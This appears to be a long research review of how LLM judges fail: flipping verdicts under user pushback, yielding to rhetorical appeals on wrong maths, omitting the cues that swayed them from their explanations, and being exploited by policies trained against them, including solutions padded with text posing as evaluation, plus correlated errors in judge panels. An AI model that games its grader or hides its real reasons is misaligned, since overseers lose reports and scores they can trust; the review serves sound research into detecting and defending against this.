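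Counting flips without sorting them can be very misleading. *FIGS* (2026) reran an earlier sycophancy test on 400 questions. The test flagged 93 cases of giving in to the user with GPT-4o as the grader, but only 40 when a Gemini model graded the same answers. A judge that read the whole exchange cleared half of those 40. In some, the model had corrected its own mistake, and in 11 only the wording had changed. *Jagged Judges* is less exposed to this problem because it separates corrections from corruptions. It also used a model to read the judges' verdicts, but a person who checked 100 of the conversations agreed closely with that model's readings.

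Some of the flips may reflect ambiguous items rather than weak judges. In one safety dataset, three people had labelled each item. When judges were told that three reviewers disagreed with them, they flipped 37% of their two-way verdicts on items that had split the human labellers, and 27% on items where all three labellers agreed. Flips on the split items may do little harm, but those on items that people found clear are harder to excuse.

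### Reacting to the challenge or to the argument

A judge may change its verdict because an objection is convincing or merely because someone objected. Dutta and Moharir's experiment helps separate the two. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking for a second look changed none. When a challenger argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, rising to 74% if the challenger cited experts.

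In another version, the challenger defended one of the two answers regardless of which one the judge had chosen, so it agreed with the judge about half the time. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts. If they had been following the arguments, nearly all of those changes would have been towards the answer the challenger defended. But the judges chose that answer slightly less often than they had after the neutral request, so about half of the changes must have gone the other way. The judges seem to have treated being questioned as a sign that they had made a mistake, whatever the challenger was arguing for. This makes them unreliable, but also harder to steer towards a particular answer than the 49% suggests.

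More pressure did not always change more verdicts. In one sequence of challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after a claim of expert disagreement, and 19% after an argument from evidence, by which point some judges had gone back to their first verdict.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected answers on which the models disagreed. They then showed each model a rival answer, either as a user's objection to its own answer or alongside its own answer for comparison. The models were more likely to accept the rival answer when it was presented as a user's objection. They were also more likely to accept it when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion, and casual objections swayed them more than formal critiques did. A developer who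 must handle appeals against a judge's verdicts could therefore present both positions together in a new prompt instead of letting the losing side argue with the judge.

As *Jagged Judges* points out, most LLM judges give a verdict once and probably never receive any pushback. In ordinary training and testing, a writer can influence the judge only through the answer itself.

### Appeals added to wrong mathematics

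*Can You Trick the Grader?* tested whether adding rhetoric to an answer can raise its score. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level questions. Fourteen LLM judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without the added rhetoric. Since the mathematics stayed the same, the difference in score is a persuasion effect in the strict sense.

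There were seven kinds of appeal. The table shows how each affected four of the judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Qwen models) on the six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per appeal. The averages are calculated from the scores reported for those cases.

| Kind of appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's supposed past verdicts | 22 | +3.2% |
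| A fair return for the writer's effort | 23 | +2.2% |
| The judge's own role and values | 20 | +1.8% |
| Approval by an expert | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority opinion | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | −1.0% |

The study reports an average rise even for pity because it averages only the cases in which an appeal worked. Averaged over all cases, appeals to pity and majority opinion lowered scores. GPT-4o marked solutions down in 28 of its 42 cases, and the appeal to majority opinion lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. An appeal can therefore backfire with a model, as a defendant's emotional statement did with some of the model jurors described earlier.

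The largest rise was 8%, when the appeal to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5-turbo was the oldest of the four judges. Without any appeal, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.06 on the same benchmark, compared with GPT-3.5-turbo's 3.88, so the choice of judge changed the average more than twice as much as the most effective appeal did.

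The scores without any rhetorical appeal are more worrying. All of these solutions contained errors, yet the four judges gave them average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Partial credit may be fair for a sound method with an arithmetic error, but a judge that gives wrong solutions 4.4 can be exploited without rhetoric. The study set no pass mark, so its results don't give a false approval rate.

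Two appeals together had a larger effect. The best combination raised the smaller Qwen model's average score on one benchmark from 3.02 to 3.34, or 10.6%. When the same judge compared two solutions side by side, adding one appeal raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to as much as 42%. Nearly all of that gain came from ties, since the rival's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. An appeal that only tips close calls has a modest influence on any single verdict, but a model trained against the judge could learn to use such appeals habitually if they reliably brought even a small gain.

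The defences the researchers tried were weak. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the appeal became part of the reasoning. This seems to conflict with the *Jagged Judges* results, in which the three models that reasoned by default resisted pressure best. The difference may be that those models had been trained to reason, whereas an older model told to explain itself may elaborate on whatever it is given.

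The study also describes no control with a neutral sentence added, so some of the smallest changes could be reactions to any extra text. Larger differences between appeals, such as the one between consistency and pity, are harder to explain that way.

The paper suggests that human evaluators, unlike models, may have been trained to recognise and discount such tactics, but it doesn't test this. A teacher might ignore a plea for sympathy, resent it or reward it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

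### Experts shown other people's marks

The closest human evidence comes from peer review. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 faculty members at US medical schools to score research proposals from 1 to 8. After giving a score, most reviewers saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, and the whole range lay above or below the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their score.

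They did so in 47.1% of reviews. In a control group of 30 reviews, the reviewers got the same chance to reconsider but saw no other scores, and nobody changed anything. Like the LLM judges, these experts were steady when left alone but much less so when they learned that others disagreed. The control group is small, though, and a true rate of up to about 10% could still have produced no changes.

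Among the reviewers, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. When the models changed their answers under pressure, their two-way verdicts tended to become stricter and their five-point ratings more lenient.

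The experts' 47% and the models' flip rates measure different things. About 87% of the experts' changes were by a single point, whereas *Jagged Judges* counts a change in a five-point rating as a flip only if it is at least two points. Under that rule, only about 5% of the expert reviews would count, even though two points is a smaller step on the experts' eight-point scale. The pressure was also different. The experts saw a set of numbers once, with no arguments, while the models read arguments written to change their verdicts, sometimes for ten turns. The models also judged items chosen for being borderline, while the experts judged whole research proposals with no known right answer.

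That last difference also means that nobody can tell which of the experts' changes made their scores more accurate and which made them less so. Several colleagues' scores are evidence about a proposal, so a reviewer who trusts them has good reason to change their own. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says that taking other opinions into account is generally good, especially those of serious experts.

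By that standard, people may change their minds too little. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that reviewers should almost always have adjusted their scores at least slightly, and cite earlier research in which people gave too little weight to advice. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) also mention frequent complaints that peer reviewers don't revise their scores enough after authors respond.

Language models can also give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule to combine this advice with its own confidence. Gemma's confidence in its first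 answer fell 2.6 times as much as the rule prescribes when the advice disagreed, but rose only 1.1 times as much as the rule prescribes when the advice agreed.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the answer is right should fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer. If its confidence falls 2.6 times as much as it should, it ends up about 36% sure and switches.

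The researchers measured these ratios in trials where Gemma couldn't see its first answer. When Gemma could see it, opposing advice led it to switch answers 39% of the time instead of 85%. After the researchers corrected for this preference for a visible answer, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the weight it deserved. The same model can therefore seem hard or easy to persuade depending on whether it can see its earlier answer. An LLM judge can normally see its verdict when challenged, so it may both favor that verdict and give too much weight to the challenge.

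The experiment included no people, and a stated accuracy of 70% is much clearer than a colleague's reputation. Still, research on advice gives some reason to expect models to revise their judgments more than people do when someone disagrees with them, though not to expect people to be right more often when they keep their original judgments.

### Reasons that leave out the cue

If a judge explained its verdicts honestly, a developer could look for bad reasons by reading the explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers labelled each text with invented details about its origin, such as the date or the writer's education, and then swapped the labels within each pair.

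On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. Its choice therefore followed the label in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Accurate explanations would have included the date at least that often, but it never appeared in GPT-4o's. For Claude 3 Haiku judging stories, the shift was 71 points, and the date never appeared in its explanations either.

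Preferring the newer answer to a factual question may be sensible, since knowledge improves, but it makes less sense for a story. In both cases, the judges justified their choices by the content of the texts, so a developer reading those reasons would not have known that the date mattered.

Two open-weight models mentioned such details in their reasons more often, but only on factual questions. On those questions, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned the date, and 76% of Qwen's mentioned the writer's education. When Qwen judged stories, education labels shifted its choices by 74 points, but its reasons mentioned them only 13% of the time.

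Judges can also mention a label that has little effect on their choices. Qwen referred to the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Labels giving the writer's gender had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned the labels. Many of its GPT-4o results are identical to those in the later study, so it adds little independent evidence about that model.

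The prompt asked for the choice first and a short reason second, which made honest explanations harder because the reason probably came too late to guide the choice. Dutta and Moharir found something similar. When judges reversed a verdict, the new explanation shared little wording with the old one, and Dutta and Moharir suspect that the judges were rationalising. But an explanation for the opposite verdict should differ, so low overlap alone is weak evidence.

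People's explanations are not reliably better. The federal judges in the war-crimes appeal wrote opinions about precedent and policy and left out the defendant's character, even though their decisions varied with it. People do sometimes name what swayed them. The freelancers who approved wrong answers about long passages sometimes cited the model's invented statistics as their reason. Teplitskiy and colleagues recount that some participants in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s admitted afterwards that they had given answers they knew were wrong, to avoid spoiling the results or angering the others.

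These examples suggest that people can report a cue when it is part of the argument or when they followed it deliberately, and may leave it out when it shouldn't count. The models' omission of dates and education would fit the same pattern, but none of these studies gave people and models the same labels and compared their reasons. A developer can see a label's influence on a model directly by swapping the labels and running the judge again, which is a better test than asking the model for its reasons. This is harder to do with human raters because they will remember the answers they have already read.

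## Models trained against a judge, and whether stronger judges or panels help

The persuaders in *Jagged Judges* had ten turns to change a verdict, while a policy in training makes thousands of attempts. Even a weakness that rarely affects a verdict can therefore shape what the policy learns.

Suppose that one wrong answer in 100 has a feature that always fools a particular judge. The chance that 300 wrong answers include at least one with the feature is

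1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With best-of-n sampling, a feature needs to appear in only one answer to be selected, as long as it earns that answer the top score. This is how a reward model choosing among 4,096 answers could pick sycophantic ones when truthful ones were available.

A group of people has some protection if its members make different mistakes. If three raters each misjudge 20% of answers independently, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same answer, which happens

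3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. Three copies of a judge that errs on 20% of answers all err on the same ones, so their majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Both cases are extremes, because real raters share some errors and real judges vary a little from run to run.

### Overoptimisation

If a policy optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model, its answers eventually get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic account of this effect, known as overoptimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed

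R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The constant α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Best-of-n sampling increases this distance, d, slowly. Since d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, 1,000 samples give a d of about 2.4 and 60,000 give only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, while a policy five times the size peaked at almost the same distance.

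Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If K is the squared distance and M the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. This study also used a reward model in place of people, so neither study shows how well human raters would resist the same optimisation.

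### Two small policies and eight judges

LLM judges can be exploited in the same way, and mathematics makes this easy to measure because the right answers are known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school word problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The eight judges, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, so no judge could look good just by being strict.

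The table shows results for the smaller policy, which initially solved 33% of a separate set of test problems. The third column gives the number of training steps, at 64 answers per step, it took for the false approval rate to rise 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | False approval rate at the start | Steps to 30% of the possible rise | False approval rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
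|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43.0% | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.8% | 17 | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 14 | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 17 | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 49 | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 19 | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 23 | 76% | 30% |

The policy needed only about 800 to 3,200 answers to get that far. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy on the test problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't explain why the smaller policy failed to improve. Training against them probably did cause its collapse to 9% or 2%, because its accuracy held at 32% when correct answers were rewarded directly.

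The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The policy had learned to write more of the plausible wrong answers that the judge already tended to accept, rather than finding a bizarre trick. A hurried person might well accept some of these answers too.

Wang found more support for the idea that exploitation depends mainly on the judge's own ability than for the theory that it gets worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to the judge. The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the policy exploited it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the gap in capability, the correlation was −0.30, and the interval included zero. In the eight combinations where Wang compared possible predictors, the judge's initial false approval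 rate predicted the depth of exploitation almost as well (0.71) as its ability to tell right from wrong answers (0.76).

It is harder to explain how quickly the judges were fooled. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet it was 3.5 times faster to reach the point of accepting half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. The gap theory predicts the opposite. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems, so the experiment barely tests a policy that is more capable than its judge. The judges also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool.

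### Which weakness a policy finds first

A policy in training may never find some of its judge's weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. They took 14 known types of worthless answer and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them, even though the judges had the correct answer for comparison. They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against these judges in 36 main runs.

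Their prediction multiplies two rates. If a policy gives N answers per training step, a share p of them have a certain flaw, and the judge accepts that flaw with probability F, then the flaw earns

N × p × F

rewards per step. Each step had 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The first should win, although the judge is weaker against the second.

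In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited had the highest predicted number of rewards. That flaw also had the highest false approval rate in only six of the 12. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before ten further runs, and nine were right. Testing only how often a judge accepts each bad answer is therefore not enough to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, because the policy also has to produce that answer.

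This limits what the 1-in-100 calculation implies for training. A flaw had to be rewarded between 234 and 804 times before the policy was clearly exploiting it, so a single lucky answer is not enough. The original policy produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to add examples to its earlier training data to study exploitation. The examples made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs and 3% to 4% in some later ones. Without them, the policy exploited no flaws in 300 steps. An optimiser can miss a very rare weakness for a long time, although a longer run or a policy with different tendencies might find it.

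All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a share q of answers wins approval, then in groups of eight an approved answer gets a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which is about 1.9 when the judge approves 20% of answers and 0.7 when it approves 64%. Those are typical rates for the hard and easy problems. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a worthless answer that gets through may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Developers are most likely to need a judge for tasks that are hard to do and to check, so this is not a reassuring place for the weakness to appear.

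### A strong policy and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests the case that Wang's experiment barely covers. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. The policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems when training began, but soon overtook it. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The reward for each solution was the average of eight verdicts from the same judge, but averaging reduces only the judge's random errors.

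The judge's behaviour also changed, although nobody was training it, because the policy's answers led it to check less. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text presented as part of the evaluation.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, and the policy exploited it faster. This fits both of the theories that Wang compared, because weakening the judge also widens the gap in ability between it and the policy. The policy also exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions instead of assessing one.

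Training a second copy of the policy to criticise each solution helped. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer than without the critic. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. But the critic was also trained to persuade the judge, so it could exploit the judge too. It won almost every case by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, until the researchers limited their length.

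Answers that exploit a judge may not impress people. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line of a conversation, with a judge scoring how closely each line matched what the person really said. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Human annotators preferred the model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time before training, but in none of 100 comparisons afterwards, because the lines had become wordy and overeager. Part of this gap comes from the difference in instructions, since the annotators chose the more natural line while the judge scored closeness to the real one. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that some reward models score meaningless text above good answers.

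### Do stronger judges resist better?

Stronger judges mostly help on tests with fixed cues. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave eight judges 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. Swapping the order of the answers flipped 32% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 55% to about 13%. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to have fewer order flips (correlation −0.96).

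The weakest judge was right on only 46% of these pairs, no better than chance. On more ordinary pairs, it was right 78% of the time, and a version with 32 billion parameters was right 77% of the time. A test made up of ordinary answers could therefore hide a large difference in how easily two judges are misled.

The newest LLM judges seem almost unaffected by the order in which they see the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The swap affected all eight typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models cost about 37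 times less to run than the LLM judges, which makes them tempting for training, where developers need a huge number of verdicts and bias does the most damage.

Stronger judges also help when a model is trained against them, but they don't remove the problem. In Wang's experiment, the larger judge in each family ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but even the best judge's false approval rate rose from 16% to 47% with the smaller policy and from 22% to 54% with the larger one. Size was a poor guide across families, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo judges ended up with false approval rates of 47% and 89%.

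A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 93.3% accurate with a version fine-tuned for checking answers that was 97.9% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the original in one of three runs and the fine-tuned version in all three. A judge with only half a billion parameters, built to verify answers, resisted every attack. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far larger general model from 2026, rejected nearly all of the worthless answers but accepted one type on 85% of problems. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted no type more than 1.5% of the time. To find out whether a policy will learn to exploit a judge during training, developers have to test the judge on bad answers that the policy is likely to produce.

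### Why nine judges may count as two

Developers often poll several models and take the majority verdict, hoping that one model's mistakes will be outvoted. This depends on how much their errors overlap. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges give nine votes. With perfect correlation, they give one.

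Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth

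9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best one. Different models came first on different datasets, so a developer without an answer key might pick the wrong one. However, a panel of 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, outperformed every member.

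Much larger panels add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models judging the same kinds of item were worth about two votes. They estimated how people divide over an item about as accurately as labels from two to four randomly chosen people did. Polling one model repeatedly is worse still. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

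| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, three datasets (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 models, three datasets (Li and colleagues) | Not given | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Five votes from one model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66 to 0.97 | 1.0 to 1.4 (calculated) |

Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, so replacing every member of a panel with a stronger one could leave it with fewer independent votes. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in small panels with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This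 raised a related measure of the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy.

### Are people more independent?

The available figures suggest so, but each has a weakness. Kohli gives effective votes for human annotators of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three datasets, roughly two to three times the models' figures. However, Kohli treated the annotators' majority answer as correct. If most annotators share a mistake, it counts as correct, so the method misses the errors that would lower the human figure most. It also counts models as wrong when they all reject such a mistake.

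Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. By the formula above, three forecasters would be worth about 1.2 votes at a correlation of 0.77 and 2.1 at 0.2. But the people and the models answered different questions. A surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with more surprises produces higher correlations for people and models alike.

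*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) did compare human and model ratings of the same material. A GPT-5 judge's ratings tracked the average human rating more closely than those of 29 of the 36 individual participants. Averaging more people's ratings brought them much closer to the overall human average, while averaging several LLM judges helped only modestly. Because the target was again the human average, this comparison also can't reveal errors that most people share.

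### Searching against a panel

A panel's effective votes matter even more when a policy is searching for its weaknesses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on how much a panel will, on average, overrate the best of K answers. If each judge's errors have a typical size σ and the panel is worth v votes, the limit is

σ√(2 ln K / v)

apart from any constant error, which doesn't affect the choice between answers. By this formula, a search through 100 answers against one judge is as dangerous as a search through 100ᵛ answers against the panel. With Kohli's 2.2 votes, that is about 23,000 answers. Nine fully independent judges would raise it to 10¹⁸, far more than any policy could write.

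So even a panel worth two votes gives useful protection against a modest search. Training can search through many more answers than that, since each of Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 76,800. The formula also assumes that very large errors are rare, as in a bell curve. A feature that fools every judge every time breaks that assumption, and adding judges with the same weakness doesn't help.

Disagreement within the panel is a poor warning sign because judges who all make the same error agree with each other. Disagreement reveals the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can separate a shared error from real quality, so a developer needs an outside check, such as verified answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, so a developer who sent only disputed items to people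 would have missed all 29 errors.

### Training against people

Whether an exploit works on people depends on whether they share the weakness behind it. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that training can exploit people's weaknesses even without querying them. By contrast, the policy that learned to predict dialogue scored well with its judge but put people off.

Human raters are slow and expensive, which limits direct attacks on them. At three minutes per answer, the time Wen and colleagues allowed for each question, one person would need 3,840 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to judge the answers in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. But 800 answers, enough to make serious progress against Wang's weakest judges, would take only 40 hours, or half a working day for ten raters. Slowness therefore makes people expensive to exploit in a long training run, but protects them less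 if they have a weakness that is easy to find.

Differences between human raters might only delay a policy from exploiting a flaw in their judgment. Lyu and colleagues found that the time before a policy exploited a flaw was roughly inversely proportional to the flaw's expected rewards per step. If that held for people, a policy would take about three times as long to exploit a flaw shared by 30% of raters as one shared by all of them. It would still learn to exploit the flaw, provided that doing so won approval more often than its other answers. Nobody has tested this, and none of these studies trained a policy equally hard against people and against models.

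These experiments leave out human raters' ability to notice patterns across answers. A rater who sees the same odd feature in answer after answer will probably become suspicious and tell someone. A judge that gets each answer in a fresh prompt can't detect the repetition, even when nearly all of the answers contain the feature. Suspicion would help less against the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiment, which have no obvious pattern.
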